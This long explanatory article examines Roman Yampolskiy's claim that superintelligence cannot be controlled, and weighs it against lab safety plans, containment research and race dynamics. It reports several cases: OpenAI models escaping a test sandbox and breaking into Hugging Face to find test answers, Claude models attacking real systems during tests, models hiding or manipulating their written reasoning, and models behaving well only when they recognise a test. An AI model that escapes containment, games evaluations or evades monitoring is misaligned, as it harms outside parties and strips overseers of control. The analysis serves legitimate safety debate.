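# Roman Yampolskiy's criticism of frontier AI labs and their safety claims

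## Who is Roman Yampolskiy, and what does he say about the AI companies?

Roman Yampolskiy is a Latvian-born computer scientist at the University of Louisville in Kentucky who works on AI safety and security. He argues that people could never keep lasting control of a superintelligence, by which he means an AI system better than all humans in all domains. This puts him at odds with frontier labs such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which train the most capable general AI models. He thinks they are building something they do not know how to control, and he has made that case on several widely heard podcasts since 2024.

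### From poker bots to impossibility results

Yampolskiy finished his doctorate at the University at Buffalo in 2008. He studied intrusion detection through behavioural biometrics, which means recognising users from their patterns of behaviour, and applied it to online poker, where casinos feared that bots would collude and cheat human players. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast Triggernometry (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026), he traced his worry about AI to those bots, saying that they kept improving and that the methods for catching them did not always keep up.

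He moved to Louisville the same year and founded a cybersecurity lab there. In a 2011 paper on what he called AI safety engineering, he argued that researchers should stop trying to give machines ethics and start building safe ones. He also set the challenge of producing a system that can prove it is safe even while it improves itself. The University of Louisville, his employer, credits him with coining the term "AI safety" (*Heading off catastrophe*, 2025).

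For some years he worked on that challenge himself. In a 2012 paper, he discussed confinement, or how to hold a dangerous AI inside a closed computing environment and limit what it can communicate to its operators. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) made engineering proposals in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, where they described containment as a tool for testing and not a lasting solution. It would give other researchers time to work on value learning (getting a system to learn what humans want) and corrigibility (getting it to accept correction). They wrote that an AI with both properties would not need a container. So as late as 2017, Yampolskiy was co-writing work that treated the problem as difficult but solvable.

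He no longer holds that view. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020) he argued that nobody can fully control advanced AI, and he put that conclusion in the title of his 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan in July 2025 that he had set out to solve the problem so that humanity could enjoy the benefits of superintelligence, but the closer he looked, the more unsolvable sub-problems he found, as with a fractal. The machine-made transcript in Speak's *#2345* is garbled in places, but this part is clear enough.

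Yampolskiy's uncontrollability thesis is that no method can keep a superintelligence under human control indefinitely. He grants that defenders can keep up for a while, and he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that developers might do a good job with the next few GPT models. But he argues that because the systems keep learning, changing and meeting hostile users, a safety method would have to work through all of it without one fatal failure, since extinction allows no second attempt. He calls such a method a "perpetual safety machine", by analogy with the physically impossible perpetual motion machine. Handing decisions to a benevolent system would not solve the problem, in his view, because a person who defers to a smarter adviser may like the results but is no longer in control. His thesis does not cover narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, which he is enthusiastic about.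 His standard example is predicting protein structures, which won Google DeepMind researchers a Nobel Prize.

Yampolskiy predicts that labs will have some success in keeping their present models well behaved, so such success does not refute him. Failures in present models also don't prove that he is right about superintelligence.

### What he has said about the labs, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 Yampolskiy signed an open letter that asked all labs to pause the training of their largest models for at least six months. His best-known early interview followed in June 2024. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he mostly discussed the labs as a group. He cited the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind only for their forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, and complained that no lab had a working safety mechanism or even a prototype. He was already saying that the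 only way to win the game is not to play it.

Yampolskiy criticized individuals more sharply in the Rogan interview of July 2025. He talked about how stock options affect judgement, and admitted that he too would probably take a $100 million offer to run a lab's safety work. He predicted that investors would replace any chief executive who stopped. He also made a sweeping claim about what the lab leaders believe. Two months later, on The Diary of a CEO, he criticized Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, first by implication and then directly. Both remarks are discussed below.

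Yampolskiy also criticized Microsoft in an undated interview, Thought Economics' *AI Safety*. The company had released a Twitter bot called Tay that users quickly taught to be abusive. By Yampolskiy's account, it made essentially the same mistake years later with OpenAI's technology, and he concluded that Microsoft had learned nothing. This is one of his easier criticisms to check because it concerns how two products behaved in public, though it has little to do with superintelligence.

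On the podcast Triggernometry in April 2026, Yampolskiy's comments about AI leaders were not all hostile. He noted that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had publicly said he was willing to pause if others slowed down. He said Elon Musk had done the right things, warning about AI and funding safety research, until Musk concluded that someone would build superintelligence anyway and that it might as well be him. Yampolskiy was almost sympathetic to the leaders in general, saying that they cannot say no to their investors and that outside pressure on every company at once would give them the excuse they need.

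In the most recent of these interviews, in September 2026, he told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), "A pause is not enough. It has to be a permanent ban."

Yampolskiy's position on the remedy changed less between 2023 and 2026 than his wording suggests. He signed a letter for a six-month pause in 2023, and in October 2025 his university reported that he wanted a pause until developers could assure safety, "if that ever occurs". Because he thinks safety is impossible, such a pause amounts to a ban, and by September 2026 he was using that word. His core argument did not change, and he referred to the perpetual safety machine in 2024 and again in both 2026 interviews.

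His examples did change. In 2024 he talked mainly about jailbreaks, where users trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. By September 2026 he could point to an actual escape. The notes to *Don't Build Gods*, an episode of The Great Simplification, list a break-in by AI models at the company Hugging Face and, shortly after that entry, his own 2012 paper on confinement.

Most of his criticism still applies to all labs alike, because his thesis is that nobody can control a superintelligence. If so, it does not matter which company builds one or, as he regularly adds, which country. His remarks about Altman are the main exception.

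### The charge that Altman broke the rules

According to Sozai's *The AI Safety Expert*, a machine-made transcript, the Diary of a CEO episode opens with a clip in which the host asks Yampolskiy what he makes of "people like Sam Altman". Yampolskiy answers that "a decade ago, we published guardrails for how to do AI right" and says, "They violated every single one." He then says that "he", presumably Altman, is "gambling 8 billion lives on getting richer and more powerful". As the clip stands, the accusation of gambling is about Altman alone, while "they" could mean OpenAI or the labs generally. However, opening clips often join answers from different points in a conversation, so Yampolskiy may not have made these remarks in sequence.

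Yampolskiy did not say in the clip which document contains the guardrails, and nothing he wrote around 2015 is an obvious match. The closest candidate is the containment guidelines, which date from 2017, with a shorter version in 2016, so "a decade ago" is roughly right. They set out seven research problems, including modelling the threat, designing tripwires that detect bad behaviour, and trading security against ease of use, rather than rules for companies. A company can neglect a research agenda, but it is hard to say what violating every item of it would mean. A 2018 proposal by Yampolskiy and Michaël Trazzi to bar an AI from reading or changing its own source code looks more like a rule, but it is only one rule and its date is further off. The "every single one" claim therefore cannot be checked, and it should not count as evidence against Altman until Yampolskiy supplies the list.

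If he did mean the containment work, OpenAI's conduct can at least be compared with it, because of an incident ten months after the interview. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #78* reports that OpenAI had removed the models' guardrails for the test and put them in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The models got out, broke into Hugging Face, and looked for the answers to the test.

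OpenAI tried to contain its models and failed, in a way that Babcock and colleagues had described nine years earlier, in 2017. They had checked the main sandboxing products and found that every one had contained a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. They recommended stacking several dissimilar barriers so that no single flaw would let an AI out. OpenAI's models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. If that flaw alone was enough, OpenAI's sandbox fell short of the 2017 recommendation. Babcock and colleagues were less accurate about motive. They expected an AI to escape to preserve itself or gain resources, whereas these models were trying to cheat on an exam.

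A critic who wants to show that OpenAI breaks guardrails would do better to cite the company's own policy than an unnamed document from a decade ago. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reports that, according to several safety experts, the hack appeared to put the models at the level of danger the policy labels "critical", at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development. This is the judgement of outside experts, and it concerns events that Yampolskiy could not have had in mind in September 2025.

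Yampolskiy's remaining charge is that Altman is gambling "8 billion lives" to become "richer and more powerful". The first part applies his uncontrollability thesis to one man, and is only as sound as that thesis. The second part is a claim about motive. Altman told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI, which weakens the claim that he wants riches but does not disprove it. As for power, Yampolskiy told Triggernometry that Altman had written a blog post about controlling the light cone of the universe, meaning everything that a civilisation could ever reach. The nearest known remark is from a 2019 stage interview, in which Altman said that OpenAI might capture all the future value in the light cone. The remark was grandiose, but he was explaining why one group of investors should not be allowed to keep that value, not stating an ambition to rule the universe.

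More recently, Altman has moved some way in Yampolskiy's direction. In November 2026, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Yampolskiy can be expected to object that a system within those limits would still be smarter than people.

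### Are the lab leaders "on record"?

Rogan said that people with money in AI expect it to be good for humanity. Yampolskiy disagreed and claimed that the lab leaders were all "on record as saying this is gonna kill us." He named Altman, said that they had all once been leaders in AI safety, and put their estimates of the chance of doom at about 30%.

These two claims do not fit together, since someone who gives a 30% chance of catastrophe thinks it probably will not happen. What the leaders have actually said is closer to the second claim, with lower numbers:

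- Altman wrote in a blog post of February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.
- Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25% in 2023, and at 25% in September 2025. Neither figure was for extinction specifically.
- Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has declined to give a number and has said only that the risk is not zero.

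All three also signed the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published in May 2023. It calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. That is a remarkable thing for the head of an AI company to sign, but the statement does not give odds or claim that AI will kill everyone.

The 30% figure also looks too high for the wider field. Yampolskiy told Rogan that machine learning experts were giving that figure in surveys. In the largest such survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

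Nine months later, Yampolskiy gave Triggernometry a milder version. He said the leaders were all on record as "recognizing AI safety as a big problem", and that before becoming chief executives they had written blog posts with very high estimates of doom. The first claim is true. The second fits Altman's 2015 post fairly well, except that the post contains no estimate. It fits Amodei only loosely, because his best-known early safety paper, from 2016, is about accidents in machine learning systems. It does not fit Hassabis, who has run DeepMind since co-founding it in 2010.

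Yampolskiy did not need to exaggerate, because the accurate version is damaging enough. The people building these systems say publicly that the systems might end in catastrophe, and they keep building them. In *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, Parekh (2026) noted that leaders of the US labs have been publishing essays since 2024 about what could go wrong, and read the essays as showing a fear of losing control.

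### What the 99% means

Many people know Yampolskiy only for his probability of AI catastrophe. Reports usually give it as 99.9%, and Fridman introduced him with 99.99% "and many more nines". When Rogan put 99.9% to him, Yampolskiy said, "It's another way of saying we can't control superintelligence indefinitely." When Fridman asked for the probability that superintelligence would destroy civilisation within a hundred years, he replied with his analogy of a perpetual safety machine, then restated the question as the chance of writing the most complex software ever on the first try and having it run for a century with zero bugs. The notes to the September 2026 episode of The Great Simplification likewise describe the figure as an impossibility claim and not a calibrated forecast, meaning one that a forecaster could test by checking how often events given 99% odds happen.

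An example he gave Rogan shows how a probability can end up with so many nines. If a system makes a billion decisions a minute and gets one in a billion wrong, it makes one mistake a minute on average. The chance that it gets through ten minutes without a mistake is about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.005%, so the chance of at least one is 99.995%. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument depends on the assumptions that the error rate never falls, that errors are independent, and above all that any single error could be the fatal one.

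If the 99% figure is a forecast, it also depends on steps that Yampolskiy's thesis doesn't cover. The probability of extinction by superintelligence is the probability that someone builds one, times the probability that humans then lose control of it, times the probability that everyone dies as a result. Even if the second probability is 1, the other two must each be at least 99% for the total to reach 99%.

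He does not seem to believe either of those. On the last term, he told Triggernometry that a superintelligence keeping humans as pets "could happen" and was one of the better outcomes. He also insists that nobody can predict what a smarter system will do, which ought to make him less sure of extinction in particular. On the first term, he spends much of his time trying to persuade governments and companies not to build superintelligence, which would be odd if he thought they were 99% certain to go ahead.

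## Does any lab know how to keep superintelligence under control?

When Yampolskiy says that the labs cannot control what they are building, he may mean any of three things, and he often moves between them within a single answer:

- No lab has a safety mechanism today, which was his complaint on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024.
- No lab has a credible plan for getting one. In 2025 he told Rogan, in Speak's transcript, that the labs ask for more money and time, or expect AI to help them, or promise to work it out when they get to superintelligence. He called all of these answers "insane".
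- No such mechanism is possible. This is his uncontrollability thesis, and in September 2026 The Great Simplification introduced him with the suggestion that safe superintelligence is "a mathematical impossibility".

If controlling superintelligence is impossible, then nobody has a mechanism or a sound plan for doing it. But the lack of a mechanism or plan does not prove that control is impossible, because an unsolved problem may still be solvable. This distinction has mattered more since September 2026, when senior researchers at two labs conceded much of what Yampolskiy says about mechanisms and plans, but not his claim that control is impossible.

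### Is there a safety mechanism today?

Yampolskiy argues that a safety mechanism must keep a system under control however capable it becomes, and he dismisses patches for known faults as "lipstick on a pig". He told Fridman that this would take tools for fully explaining how the system works, predicting its intermediate steps as well as its final goal, controlling it in some form, verifying it, and communicating with it without the ambiguity of human language. No lab claims to have all these tools, so he is right on this point.

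He cites jailbreaks as support, and suspects that every large language model has been made to do something its developers did not intend. Jailbreaks are weaker evidence than he suggests, because a person is still directing the model, even if it isn't the person the developer had in mind. Fridman objected that giving an unintended answer is very different from killing billions of people. Yampolskiy replied that the damage is proportional to what the system can do, so failures will do more harm as systems become more capable.

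His point about testing is better. A test can catch a model lying, but no test can show that it never will, because the model may behave well only when it recognises a test, or may change later. Testers also cannot look for abilities they have not thought of. He compared this to meeting a savant who can multiply 20-digit numbers, a skill you would have to know to ask about. Fridman doubted that a model's hidden abilities could be orders of magnitude greater than its visible ones, and Yampolskiy had little to add except that there are always unknown unknowns.

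Since then, one of the labs' main checks has become less reliable. OpenAI reads its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. In *An Alien Mind*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that this works less and less well. Models have become better at manipulating their written reasoning, and they can do more without writing any. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported a similar trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

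Failures outside the laboratory also came to light in the summer of 2026, including OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Manx Radio reported that one of the four incidents dated from January, about eight months before the public heard of it.

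These incidents show that current training does not reliably carry over to new situations. Pachocki noted that the models that attacked Hugging Face kept to one boundary, against manipulating people, but ignored the spirit of other things OpenAI had taught them. Human error also contributed, though, and a badly configured test is poor evidence of what a well-configured one could contain.

The labs still rate the danger from present models as low. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that lead towards a catastrophe. According to *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026), Anthropic reported in August 2026 that the risk from AI that carries out research by itself was low, though it was less confident than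 before. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, likewise wrote in September 2026 that the risk from present models was low, but he was worried about AI building smarter versions of itself.

### Do the labs have a plan?

AI labs have published a good deal that looks like a plan for controlling superintelligence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two lines of defence against a misaligned model. Developers try to train the model to have the right aims, using AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. In case that fails, they also monitor the model and limit its access, as they would with an untrusted employee. The researchers had in mind a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, which is well short of what Yampolskiy means by superintelligence.

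Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set out which safeguards each company should have in place at each level of dangerous capability. A lab can use these rules to decide when to add safeguards or stop, but the rules do not provide the safeguards themselves.

A safety case is an attempt to show that the protection is good enough. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced them. Yampolskiy has put his name to a favourable account of the method. Janků, Reddel and colleagues, in *We have no science of safe AI*, a report that he co-wrote for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, called it transferable from aerospace, though still in its infancy for AI. They described four arguments for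 a developer to use in turn as systems grow more powerful:

1. The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
2. It is able to, but the controls around it are strong enough.
3. The controls might fail, but the system is trustworthy.
4. Credible AI advisers say that it is safe, and people defer to them.

Yampolskiy endorses that last step, which is odd because he argues elsewhere that people who defer to a smarter adviser have already lost control.

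Deferring to AI advisers is close to what the labs have in mind for the hardest part of the problem. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. Hubinger argued for the same approach in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a late 2025 essay he adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff. Researchers would get as far as they could by themselves, then have the best available model do the work needed to align stronger ones, which he called "a very good plan".

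Yampolskiy thinks using AI to make AI safe is circular. If aliens gave us a well-aligned superintelligence, he told Fridman, we could use it to make our own safe AI. Otherwise, we would need a system we had already proved safe in order to verify a new one of equal or greater complexity.

The usual reply to this catch-22 is that people can align one model, use it to help check a slightly more capable successor, and repeat the process, so that each checker is close enough to the next system to understand what it is doing. This is a fair answer, but errors can build up along the chain. If each handover succeeds 99% of the time, 20 in a row succeed 82% of the time and 50 in a row about 60%. A model with an unnoticed fault may also pass it on, because it helps to design and check the next one.

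Hubinger had his own reservations. The automated researcher has to be aligned, people may still have to do much of the hard work, and a lab in a race may not have time to wait for answers. He also explained why success with present models is weak evidence. As long as a person can read a record of what a model did and tell whether it was bad, developers have a reliable signal to train against. They lose that signal when a system is smarter than its overseers. He was still most concerned about training models on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, because that rewards gathering resources and influence. Early in 2024 he had given this a 20–25% chance of becoming a catastrophic problem.

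Yampolskiy doubts that money will help. He told Fridman that ten times the computing power gets you a better model, but that giving ten times the money to a safety organisation such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute does not get you ten times the safety. The comparison is lopsided because he expects only a better model from capability research but a tenfold return from safety research. It is also hard to test because there is no unit of safety. Pachocki gave some grounds for optimism, writing that the useful safety methods so far have come out of general progress in AI and that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But he also warned that alignment may not improve faster than intelligence does, which is Yampolskiy's concern.

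### What the labs' own researchers conceded

The clearest support for Yampolskiy on this question came from Anthropic. On 9 September 2026, Hubinger wrote on X that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve it. His post, which Maxwell reproduces, was a reply to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the company.

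This is hard to reconcile with his essay unless he was using "plan" in two senses. Hubinger thinks Anthropic has a good research programme, but apparently not one that anyone can count on to work. If a credible plan means one that can be counted on, then Hubinger, who is in charge of the work, agrees with Yampolskiy that Anthropic lacks one.

His colleague Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, also wrote, in a personal capacity, that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs ..." (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

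Pachocki, writing three days before Hubinger, was more guarded. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This is a narrower claim than "no lab has solved alignment", because his complaint was about speed. He wanted labs to slow down voluntarily until they had shared safety standards, and to keep working on the problem.

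Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN on AI, suggested that some of this messaging could be "PR and marketing", according to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). Marketing might explain dramatic talk of extinction, which makes the product sound powerful, but it doesn't explain well why the head of alignment science at a company preparing to sell shares would say that the company has no plan.

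Hubinger also put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* rightly treats this as a personal estimate, not a company forecast. The figure is far below Yampolskiy's 99%, which suggests that Hubinger does not think the lack of a plan today proves there will never be one.

Other researchers are more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought that current strategies would be enough. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Both made these judgements before the break-ins of July 2026 became known.

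### Would gradual progress give enough warning?

Fridman's main argument was that the labs do not need a finished plan yet because models improve step by step. Developers can learn from GPT-4 roughly what kinds of danger GPT-5 will bring, and build defences as the dangers appear. If he is right, the lack of a safety mechanism today matters less, provided that warnings come early and people act on them.

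Yampolskiy replied that developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. A model in a nine-month training run might pass human level in the second month, so testing would start when the system was already dangerous. He also expected a capable system to bide its time while it gathered resources. He thought smaller accidents would work like vaccines, because people would see that everyone was still alive and carry on.

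The events of 2026 support part of what each man said. As Fridman had hoped, warnings came from systems that were far from able to destroy civilisation. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. The warnings led to some caution, but not yet to a method for controlling superintelligence.

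### Is control impossible?

Yampolskiy tried to show that it is with the arithmetic he gave Rogan, in which a tiny error rate leads to near-certain failure within minutes. He gave Fridman a longer version, with a billion decisions a second for a hundred years. That comes to about 3 × 10¹⁸ decisions. To keep the chance of any fatal error below 1%, the system could make no more than about one fatal error per 3 × 10²⁰ decisions, a rate no engineer could establish by testing.

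However, both versions rest on doubtful assumptions. A program that handles one case correctly will usually handle a million similar cases correctly, so errors are not independent and the raw number of decisions overstates the risk. This can also make things worse, since a single flaw may appear in every copy at once. Most errors are not fatal or irreversible, and much of safety engineering consists of catching them before they spread.

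Long-run survival depends on whether the risk keeps falling. A constant 1% yearly chance of a fatal failure leaves a 37% chance of surviving a century and almost none of surviving a thousand years. But if the chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk over all future time is only about 2%. Yampolskiy expects the risk to rise as systems become more capable than their overseers, while the labs hope that better methods will reduce it, and these calculations don't show who is right.

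In 2011 Yampolskiy called for proofs of safety, but he came to think they could bring us closer to certainty without ever reaching it. This argument from verification does not depend on error rates. A program that checks other programs may itself contain bugs, so it needs its own checker, and so on without end. A system that rewrites its own code can invalidate an earlier proof. And nobody knows how to prove things about the physical world, such as whether a person is happy.

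The endless regress is the least troubling of these problems in practice. A proof checker can be a program small enough for people to inspect closely, and it can confirm proofs it could never have found, even those written by a far more capable system. The difficulty with the physical world is more serious, because a checker is useful only if someone can write down what it should check, and "does not harm people" is not a mathematical statement.

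None of this proves the "mathematical impossibility" mentioned in the podcast's introduction. Yampolskiy told Fridman that he had co-written a survey of about 50 impossibility results that "may or may not be relevant" to AI safety, and that there were not enough researchers to investigate them all. He complained to Rogan that nobody had published a proof that the problem is solvable. That complaint is reasonable, but the lack of such a proof does not show that the problem is unsolvable.

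Yampolskiy told Rogan that when he argues nobody can guarantee that software is safe, people answer that everyone already knows that. This is a better objection than he allows, since no aircraft, drug or reactor is perfectly safe either. He replies that extinction allows no second attempt, so the system has to be 100% safe all the time. That is a good reason to hold AI to a much higher safety standard than aircraft, but it does not make zero the only acceptable risk. People already live with some risk of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war, and might reasonably accept a smaller risk from an AI that reduced those others.

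Yampolskiy is probably right if he means that nobody can guarantee perfect control forever, and many of his critics would agree. But he has not shown that nobody can ever make the risk small enough to accept. Janků and colleagues, including Yampolskiy, did not claim this. They called safe AI "an unsolved scientific problem" and asked governments to fund a science of it, which would be strange if they all thought the science could not succeed.

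Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the impossibility claim on different grounds. In a post that Fridman read out, he argued that people build AI and decide what it becomes, so they control the risks. Yampolskiy answered that this was true of older programs, which people wrote by hand. He said developers now supply data and computing power, as if watering a plant, and then spend years finding out what has grown. Pachocki now describes the process similarly, writing that AI is "grown more than designed" and that the results of OpenAI's large training runs sometimes surprise the company.

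The computer scientist Cal Newport, in a hostile reply to Hubinger, accurately described an AI agent as an old-fashioned program that repeatedly sends prompts to a language model. But understanding that simple program is not enough to predict what the model will answer, so designing the system, in LeCun's sense, is not enough to control it. LeCun is right, though, that people choose whether to build these systems, and Yampolskiy's request that they not build them also depends on their having that choice.

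## Do competition and money keep the labs from slowing down?

Yampolskiy asks the people who run the labs not to build superintelligence, but he doubts that any of them could stop alone. He argues that a lab with a small lead in AI captures most of the profit, so each lab takes risks that all of them would rather avoid. If a chief executive refused to continue, investors would appoint someone who would. The staff also have a financial reason to think the work is safe. According to Speak's transcript, he told Rogan that ordinary people can see that building superintelligence is a bad idea, but with "some training and some stock options" you start to believe you can manage it.

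He expected that he too would give in to the $100 million offer, because "it's very hard for agents not to get corrupt" when the reward is that large.

His point about pay is plausible but hard to test. People who think control is impossible mostly don't apply for jobs building superintelligence, so the labs would be full of optimists even if they paid badly. Anthropic's researchers also admitted in September 2026 that alignment was unsolved, despite the prospect of a share listing.

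### The race in numbers

Yampolskiy compared the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which each player does better by acting selfishly, even though both would be better off if they cooperated.

Suppose two labs can each either race towards superintelligence or stop. If both stop, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. Each lab does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival stops and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. So both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they stopped.

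These payoffs apply only if the winner can control what it builds. If Yampolskiy is right that nobody can, any outcome in which someone builds superintelligence is a disaster for both labs, say −100 each. A lab then gains nothing by racing, because if its rival stops, racing lowers its payoff from 3 to −100, and if its rival races, it gets −100 either way. The race therefore depends on the labs believing that control is possible. This is why Yampolskiy tries to persuade their leaders that stopping is in their own interest because superintelligence would kill them along with everyone else.

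But a lab does not have to be sure it can control superintelligence to keep racing. Suppose both labs think there is a 25% chance of disaster if anyone builds it. Amodei gave the same figure in 2025 for the chance of things going catastrophically wrong. The table gives one lab's average payoff in each case.

| What the labs believe | Both stop | It races, rival stops | It stops, rival races | Both race |
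|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control is certain | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Control is impossible | 3 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| 25% chance of disaster | 3 | −22 | −24.25 | −23.5 |

At a 25% chance of disaster, each lab would stop if it could count on the other to stop too. On these numbers, if its rival had stopped, a lab would race only if it put the chance of disaster below about 1%. But at 25%, a lab that expects its rival to race does slightly better by racing too. Mistrust can therefore keep two labs racing even when both fear the outcome, so persuading their leaders of the danger may not be enough to stop them.

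This result is fragile, though, because it assumes that a second lab joining the race adds no danger. If joining raised the chance of disaster from 25% to just 26%, the lab would do better to stay out. A lab that says "someone else will build it anyway" is therefore making the strong claim that its own work adds almost no risk.

### Must the companies put profit first?

Yampolskiy has also claimed that the companies' only legal obligation is to make money for their investors. This is wrong for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter.

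OpenAI took this form in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that on questions of safety and security, the directors would consider only the company's mission and not its shareholders' profits. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can choose most of the board. Anthropic kept its legal form when it went public, listing on Nasdaq on 19 November as "Anthropic, PBC", according to a photograph caption in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (2026).

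Google DeepMind comes closest to Yampolskiy's description, because it is wholly owned by Alphabet, an ordinary corporation. Even so, US courts give directors wide freedom to judge what is good for shareholders in the long run, so a board that delayed a product because it seemed dangerous would face little legal risk. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also hold about half of the shareholder votes, so other investors could not easily replace a chief executive they both supported.

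However, the special legal forms offer less protection than they seem to. Delaware law does not specify how much weight directors must give the public benefit, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the directors' choice. Under the terms Anthropic published in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is better evidence for Yampolskiy's view than anything in company law. The nonprofit board, which had no duty to investors, dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff, many of whom were expecting to sell shares, threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. They had not been trying to halt development,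 so the episode doesn't directly show what would happen to a chief executive who did. But it suggests that a legal right to put the mission first does little if staff and money can go elsewhere.

### Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier

Amodei accepts much of this. Quartz reported that in a January 2026 essay he called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a commercially driven race to the bottom can make the risks more acute. But he thinks a careful company can do more good by competing than by staying out, because it can start what he calls a race to the top.

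In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when a recruit picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few of these messages, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do so too (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). This is the sort of thing Amodei's theory predicts, but both companies were under intense political pressure that week, so Anthropic's example may not have been OpenAI's only reason.

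Amodei admits that the theory has a drawback. Anthropic has more influence over other companies when it is in the lead, but its lead also speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), objected that Anthropic induces its rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to the top. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them justifies speeding up the race. He also pointed out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

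Amodei claims that Anthropic makes the industry safer than it would be otherwise. If so, that would justify racing in the game above, because the lab's presence would lower the chance of disaster. But nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic in it, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the answer. It is fairly believable that Anthropic spreads good practices to other companies, but much less clear whether this makes up for the extra speed.

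Amodei also wrote that he thinks safe AI is possible, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So he and Yampolskiy agree that a lab should stop if control is impossible, but Yampolskiy thinks it is impossible.

### Would a rival or China build it anyway?

Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. If they slowed more than that, he argued, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and create a serious national security risk. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, goes further and treats the risk of China catching up as a reason not to slow down at all.

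When Rogan raised a version of this argument, Yampolskiy gave his usual reply that it does not matter which country builds an uncontrollable system. But he conceded that in the short term the argument "makes perfect sense" for military AI, because whoever has the better system will win.

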